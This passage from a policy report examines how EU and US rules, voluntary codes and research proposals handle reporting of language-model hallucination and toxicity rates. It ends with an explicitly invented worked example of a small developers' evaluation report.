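The Act doesn't specify which evaluations a developer must run. *Annex XI*, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the minimum contents of the documentation in two lists. The first applies to every model and includes architecture, training data and energy use, but not evaluation results. The second applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. It requires developers to describe their evaluations in detail, with results, criteria and metrics. Neither list mentions hallucination or toxicity. It isn't obvious that the developer of a smaller model would break the law by never measuring hallucination.

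Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a *Model Documentation Form* that signatories can fill in. The form has no field for evaluation results, although it has one for the energy used in training, to two significant figures. The closest fields cover how the developer checked the training data for illegal material and bias, which is weak evidence of what the finished model writes.

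Very little of this reaches the public. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but the code only encourages them to publish the rest. Businesses that build products on a model can request further information if they need it to understand the model's limitations, and signatories normally have 14 days to provide it. A company building a medical chatbot could presumably ask for a hallucination rate this way, although the developer could object that the information is a trade secret.

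The code's separate chapter on safety and security covers models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories must consider a model's tendency to hallucinate as a possible source of risk. The chapter also gives hateful and false content as examples of what could create a systemic risk. But every signatory must assess four specific risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. A signatory has to evaluate hallucination or hateful output under this chapter only if it decides the problem is serious enough to count as a systemic risk.

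If it does, the evaluation must be valid and reproducible, and independent evaluators must normally take part. The developer also can't store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs without their permission. This restriction would help with the problem Fraser's team had when OpenAI flagged its account during a harmful-content test, but only for evaluations that fall under the chapter.

The rules have two large gaps. First, companies that don't sign the Code of Practice must still obey the Act, but they can choose how to show that they do. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list. Second, the documentation duties don't apply to models under a free and open licence unless they have systemic risk. These are the models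 that other people most often modify, and many of their developers have no other reason to document them.

### US rules

The US has no general federal law requiring documentation for language models, but the federal government sets conditions on the ones it buys. In the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), the director of the White House budget office, tells agencies to include two principles in their contracts, ideological neutrality and "truth-seeking". Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

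Under the memo, agencies must ask vendors for a model card, system card or data card, an acceptable-use policy, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for benchmark scores on honesty or accuracy, and for details of how training affected "the factuality and grounding" of the output. A vendor could therefore meet the minimum with a card that contains no hallucination results. The memo has even less on toxicity. An agency may ask what kinds of output the vendor's filters restrict, but neither of the memo's principles covers abusive language.

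The memo binds agencies and affects vendors through their contracts. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The rules don't automatically cover models that an agency gets under a free, open-source licence, and they expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

Individual agencies can go further. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), the Department of Energy tells its contracting officers to include minimum accuracy thresholds in their requirements and requires validation tests before a system goes into use. Each contract sets its own threshold. This could make a hallucination rate a contractual obligation, but a threshold for accuracy alone would reward guessing. To get a model that acknowledges uncertainty, as the memo requires, an officer would also need to set a limit on wrong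 answers.

NIST's Generative AI Profile, from July 2024, is the official US document that deals most directly with hallucination and toxicity. It lists hallucination, which it calls "confabulation", as one of 12 risks, and also covers hateful and abusive content. It suggests ways to manage each risk, such as checking the citations in a model's output before release. The profile is voluntary and doesn't prescribe a test or a format for the results. However, the Department of Energy expects the systems it buys to follow NIST's risk-management guidance, so a contract can make that guidance binding.

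State laws mostly address problems other than hallucination and toxicity. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risks, such as an attack that could kill more than 50 people. Another California law requires a summary of the training data. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also focuses on severe harms. A Texas law allows the attorney general, after a complaint, to demand the metrics a company uses to evaluate an AI system and the system's known limitations. The law doesn't require companies to measure hallucination, but it could uncover unpublished results.

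| Rule | Hallucination | Toxicity | Who receives the information | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Results of the developer's evaluations; no test specified | Same | Authorities, on request | Yes, except for most openly licensed models |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Detailed description and results; no test specified | Same | Authorities, on request | Yes |
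| EU code, documentation form | Neither a measurement nor a description | Same | Authorities and businesses that use the model | Voluntary |
| EU code, safety chapter | Possible source of risk to consider | Possible risk to consider | AI Office | Voluntary |
| US procurement memo | Card required; accuracy and honesty scores optional | Agency may ask about filters | The agency buying the model | On agencies, and on vendors by contract |
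| NIST profile | Suggested measures | Suggested measures | Nobody in particular | Voluntary |
| California's frontier AI law | Neither | Neither | The public and the state | Yes, for the largest developers |

### When a published rate turns out to be doubtful

Developers can face enforcement under ordinary consumer law over the figures they publish. In September 2024, the attorney general of Texas announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that if it advertised such figures again, it would explain what they meant and how it had calculated them, or hire an independent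 auditor to check them.

The settlement did not establish the true rate, which would have been extremely hard to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 100,000 would require checking about 300,000 independent summaries, even if the test found no severe hallucinations. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours. An automatic grader would be faster, but if it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 good summaries, it would produce 100 false alarms for every real error at the advertised rate. The rate also depends on what counts as "severe", so a company could lower it by defining the word more narrowly.

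The settlement's terms are a sensible minimum for any published rate. But this kind of consumer law applies to claims companies make, so a developer that publishes no hallucination rate can't be accused of exaggerating it. Since the rules above rarely require a figure, a cautious lawyer might advise a company not to publish one. Better advice would be to publish the rate with a clear definition, a method and a margin of error, which carries much less legal risk than a bare claim in an advertisement.

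### Why no test has become standard

Disagreement about what hallucination and toxicity are may partly explain the lack of common standards, but it can't be the only reason, because toxicity research did have a standard tool, Perspective API, despite that disagreement. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues attribute its success partly to good timing and Google's backing. It came out in 2017, when Germany was passing a law that made platforms remove illegal posts, and newspapers such as the New York Times adopted it. A free and convenient test can therefore become standard without being especially valid.

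No hallucination test has matched the success of Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, probably because people want different things from a hallucination test. As Tang and colleagues note, a doctor may need to know how often a model invents medical details, while a journalist may care more about bias or factual accuracy. A novelist wants the model to make things up. Toxicity varies with the audience too, but Perspective API at least gave every user a number for any short text.

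Popular tests also become less informative over time. The best models now make very few errors on LongFact, and developers have had years to train on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. P1, the developer at a startup whom Tang and colleagues interviewed, said that a fixed set of questions stops reflecting performance as the world changes. Whoever runs a standard test therefore has to keep replacing its questions.

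Hartmann and colleagues argue that grants usually end long before a measuring tool stops needing maintenance, and that universities treat maintenance as a service to colleagues, not as research that earns promotion. They think these problems matter more than any technical obstacle. Their explanation is convincing for toxicity, where researchers relied on one company's free service and built no replacement. It is less convincing for hallucination, where Artificial Analysis, Vectara and Google all pay to maintain tests because they have a business interest in doing so.

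Each company has reason to promote its own benchmark and little to gain from adopting a rival's test on which its own model does badly. OpenAI's private hallucination test, for example, may well be closer to real use than a public quiz, but no competitor can run it.

### One common test or several narrow ones?

A single test would make it easy to compare models and hard to hide a missing score. It would also limit cherry-picking. Suppose two models are equally reliable and someone runs ten independent tests on both. The chance that a given model comes first on at least one of them is

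1 − 0.5^10 ≈ 99.9%.

If developers can choose which test to report, almost any of them can truthfully announce that their model hallucinates less than a competitor's.

A single test has to combine behaviors that should be measured separately. For example, the overall score on Google's FACTS suite hides the fact that OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 have opposite strengths. A general toxicity score has the same weakness, since a threat, a friendly swear word and a polite insult to an ethnic group can all affect it. Hartmann and colleagues therefore want several instruments, each with its own definition, under shared management.

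This is the better option if it comes with a rule about which tests developers must report. For hallucination, three tests would cover most uses: one where the model answers from memory, one where it answers from a supplied document, and one where it can search the web. A developer would report every test that fits the model's stated uses and write "not run" beside any it skipped. The FACTS suite already comes close to this, although many developers might prefer a version that a competitor doesn't own.

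Toxicity is harder to standardise because two audiences can reasonably disagree about how toxic the same output is. Developers could still agree to state whose judgment they used, and to report separately how often the model was abusive without provocation and how often it complied with requests for abuse. Readers could then tell whether two scores were comparable, though often they would not be.

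Shared management has a precedent. In 2022, Meta transferred Dynabench, its platform for testing language models, to MLCommons instead of closing it. MLCommons, which also runs AILuminate, has companies among its members, so it isn't wholly independent of the industry, but a test there would be less likely to end because one company changed its priorities.

### Ten requirements for a measuring tool

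Hartmann and colleagues list ten requirements for whatever replaces Perspective API. They consider seven relevant to any measuring tool, so those seven could also apply to a hallucination test.

| Requirement | What it involves | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, data and metric, with a fixed version | Any tool |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where that stops applying | Any tool |
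| Context | Take account of the speaker, the target and earlier messages | Abusive language |
| Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how far people agree | Disputed concepts |
| Multiple languages | Report performance separately for each language | Any tool |
| Independence | Keep the tool separate from what it evaluates | Any tool |
| Transparency | Open the weights, training data and labelling rules to audit | Any tool |
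| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with affected communities and record their disagreements | Disputed concepts |
| Accountability | Audit the tool continuously and publish the fixes | Any tool |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding over several institutions | Any tool |

The first two take little effort and would prevent many of the problems with Perspective API. Developers of the lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source testing program, already give each test a version number and record any change that would affect scores. But Hartmann and colleagues found no toxicity classifier that meets both.

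Some of the other requirements conflict with each other or with practical needs. A tool that accounts for who is speaking to whom needs more personal data, often about the victims of abuse. Publishing the backgrounds of the people who labelled the data could expose them too. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge both risks. Full openness about a hallucination test would also make it harder to keep the questions out of models' training data.

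Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate what a tool that met all ten requirements would cost. As a first step, they propose that the main academic associations for computing, computational linguistics and communication research set up a permanent working group with its own funding. That seems reasonable, but it depends on institutions they criticise for undervaluing this work.

### Shared formats and shared responsibility

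A less ambitious remedy is to record results in a common file format. The EvalEval coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers that produced the survey by Reuel and colleagues, has developed one called Every Eval Ever. It stores each score with details such as the model, the settings, the metric and who ran the test. With enough results in this format, a program could find every score recorded for a model and separate the developer's scores from outsiders'.

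A shared format would have prevented some of the confusion over Gemini 4 Carbon's two hallucination rates, because it would have listed the effort setting for each one. It would also make missing information easy to spot. But it can't make different tests comparable or improve a badly chosen benchmark.

Reuel and colleagues also want laws that require developers to disclose more. Because outsiders can often measure hallucination and toxicity, a law requiring developers to disclose version changes, system prompts and grading rules might be more useful here than one requiring a particular score. It would let other people check the figures, and it wouldn't tie the law to a benchmark just as that benchmark became too easy for models.

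Tang and colleagues want the people who write model cards to have simple protocols for testing bias and ready-made templates for red-teaming, which would help developers like P4 who don't know where to start. They also want developers to state their doubts about the test itself in the card, for example that a benchmark may not measure what readers care about. For toxicity, a developer could use the method from Guerdan and colleagues to report the range of scores that different reasonable labels produce.

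A statement of uncertainty is useful only if it is specific. Developers would soon paste "Toxicity is subjective" into every card, as P5's team did with its disclaimer. Readers can use a statement like "Two of our five raters thought this kind of reply was insulting" because it shows how much the raters disagreed and about what.

Tang and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility into visible roles. The original developer would document the training data, whoever fine-tuned the model would report how it performed in its new field, and the company that deployed it would monitor its use. Platforms could notify people further down the chain when a card changed. The EU code similarly requires a signatory who modifies someone else's model to document only the modification. Clear roles would help P11, who assumed that somebody else might be checking for bias. They would help less if volunteers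 have no time or nobody notices that a role is unfilled.

They also propose badges and thank-you buttons for people who write good documentation. These might encourage hobbyists who have never had a response to their cards, but they would be unlikely to influence P1's company, which had a commercial reason to put efficiency first.

### Can a language model write the card?

In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tested two tools for automating model cards, using 48 models from Hugging Face. MCTidy rearranges an existing card to fit the template by Mitchell and colleagues. MCGenie writes a new card from the files and papers that accompany a model.

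MCTidy lost little information. For the typical card, 4.5% of the items on a checklist of its original contents were missing afterwards, and 1.9% of sections contained misplaced material. Its most useful feature here is that it writes "Not available" in any section for which the original card has no information, so readers can see at once when a developer gave no evaluation results.

Of the 48 cards MCGenie wrote, 26 (54%) had no factual errors, and the other 22 typically had one inaccurate section each. Many errors were speculation or citations that didn't support the text. An associated research paper improved the results more than any other input, which is a problem because models without a paper are often the ones that most need documentation. The tool may also do worse on an obscure model with a few configuration files, because Toma and colleagues started with the 1,000 most popular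 models and kept only those with long cards in English.

The generated cards also had an average similarity to the originals of about 0.9 out of 1. Similarity is a weak check on numbers, because a card that gave a hallucination rate of 4% when the original gave 40% would still have almost the same wording.

*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, contains 2,541 sets of linked papers, code and model or dataset pages. It shows a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness. A program that fills in more of the card is more likely to include something the sources don't support. Language models produced the reference cards. Two experts rated a sample of them about 4.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.3 for unedited drafts, so they are a decent but imperfect standard.

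Neither approach can supply results for a test that nobody ran. If a developer has never measured hallucination, a reliable program will leave the section blank, and a less reliable one may invent a rate. Automatic tools are best for tidying a card, finding its gaps and drafting the routine parts, but a person still has to run the tests and check every number.

### A report that two people could write

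Suppose two developers fine-tune an open-weight model, Wren-8B, to answer tenants' questions about housing documents, and release it under a free licence. The EU's documentation duties probably wouldn't apply to them, and the US procurement memo wouldn't automatically cover their model. They decide to report hallucination and toxicity anyway. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Hallucination | Toxicity |
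|---|---|---|
| Definition | An answer with at least one claim that the supplied document does not support | A reply that at least three of five tenants on a panel find insulting, demeaning or hateful |
| Test | 300 questions about 300 housing documents; for 60 of them, the document does not contain the answer | 3,000 opening messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations; in 600, the user is rude |
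| Settings | Version 1.0, uncompressed; published system prompt; temperature 0.7; one answer each; no web search | Same |
| Grader check | The developers graded the answers by hand without knowing which model wrote them. Both graded the same 60 and agreed on 57 | An open-weight classifier flagged 60 replies, and the panel read them all. The developers read 600 of the others and found none to refer to the panel |
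| Result | Document contains the answer: 16 of 240, or 6.7% (± 3.2 points). Document does not: 20 of 60, or 33% (± 12 points) | 12 of 3,000, or 0.4% (95% interval 0.2% to 0.7%), plus any that the classifier missed |
| Abstentions | 5 of the 240 answerable questions; 40 of the 60 unanswerable ones | Does not apply |
| Original model | 28 of 240 answerable questions, or 11.7%; the gap is 5.0 points (± 3.6) | Not run |
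| Not tested | Answers without a document; documents over 20 pages; follow-up questions; other languages; compressed versions | Requests for abuse; deliberate attacks; stereotypes that appear only across many replies; long conversations; other languages |

The developers would also publish the questions, the classifier's exact version and instructions, and the individual grades.

They give two hallucination rates because the combined rate of 12% depends on how many unanswerable questions they included. If half the questions had been unanswerable, the same model would have scored about 20%. The separate rates are also more useful. A housing charity could see that Wren-8B is fairly reliable when the document covers the question, but invents an answer a third of the time when the document doesn't. The charity might then have staff check that a document covers the question before they rely on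 the model.

The card should say that the toxicity test may have missed some toxic replies. The developers found none among the 600 unflagged replies they read, but up to about 0.5% of all unflagged replies could still be toxic. A cautious upper limit for the whole test is therefore about 1.2%, three times the headline figure. One or two panel members also objected to a further nine replies, and a service that wanted to avoid offending anyone could count those too, for a rate of 0.7%. The panel's five tenants are too few to represent all tenants, so the card should describe how the developers recruited them.

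The work would take roughly 70 hours, or about one week for each developer. Writing 300 questions at five minutes each takes 25 hours. Grading 600 answers, half from Wren-8B and half from the original model, takes about 30 hours at three minutes each. Both developers read 60 of those answers, which adds three hours. The toxicity check takes about five hours of reading, and setting up the tests and writing the report take the remaining time. Paying five panel members for an hour each might cost $125, and renting a graphics chip for the model and the classifier should cost less than $20.

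A team whose members could each spare only one day could write 100 answerable questions and grade only Wren-8B's answers. This would take about 13 hours and give a margin of error of about five percentage points on a rate near 7%. The result would still be far more informative than a warning that language models sometimes hallucinate. For toxicity, the team could link to the original developer's results and state that it had not checked whether fine-tuning had changed them.

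Two people could not run every test. Repeating both tests in ten languages would take months and need native speakers. A serious red-teaming exercise requires skill as well as time. Showing that the toxicity rate was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 replies with no toxicity and a classifier that missed almost no toxic replies. A large developer could pay for all of this. The two developers can easily list these tests as not run, so that anyone who needs the results knows to get them elsewhere.
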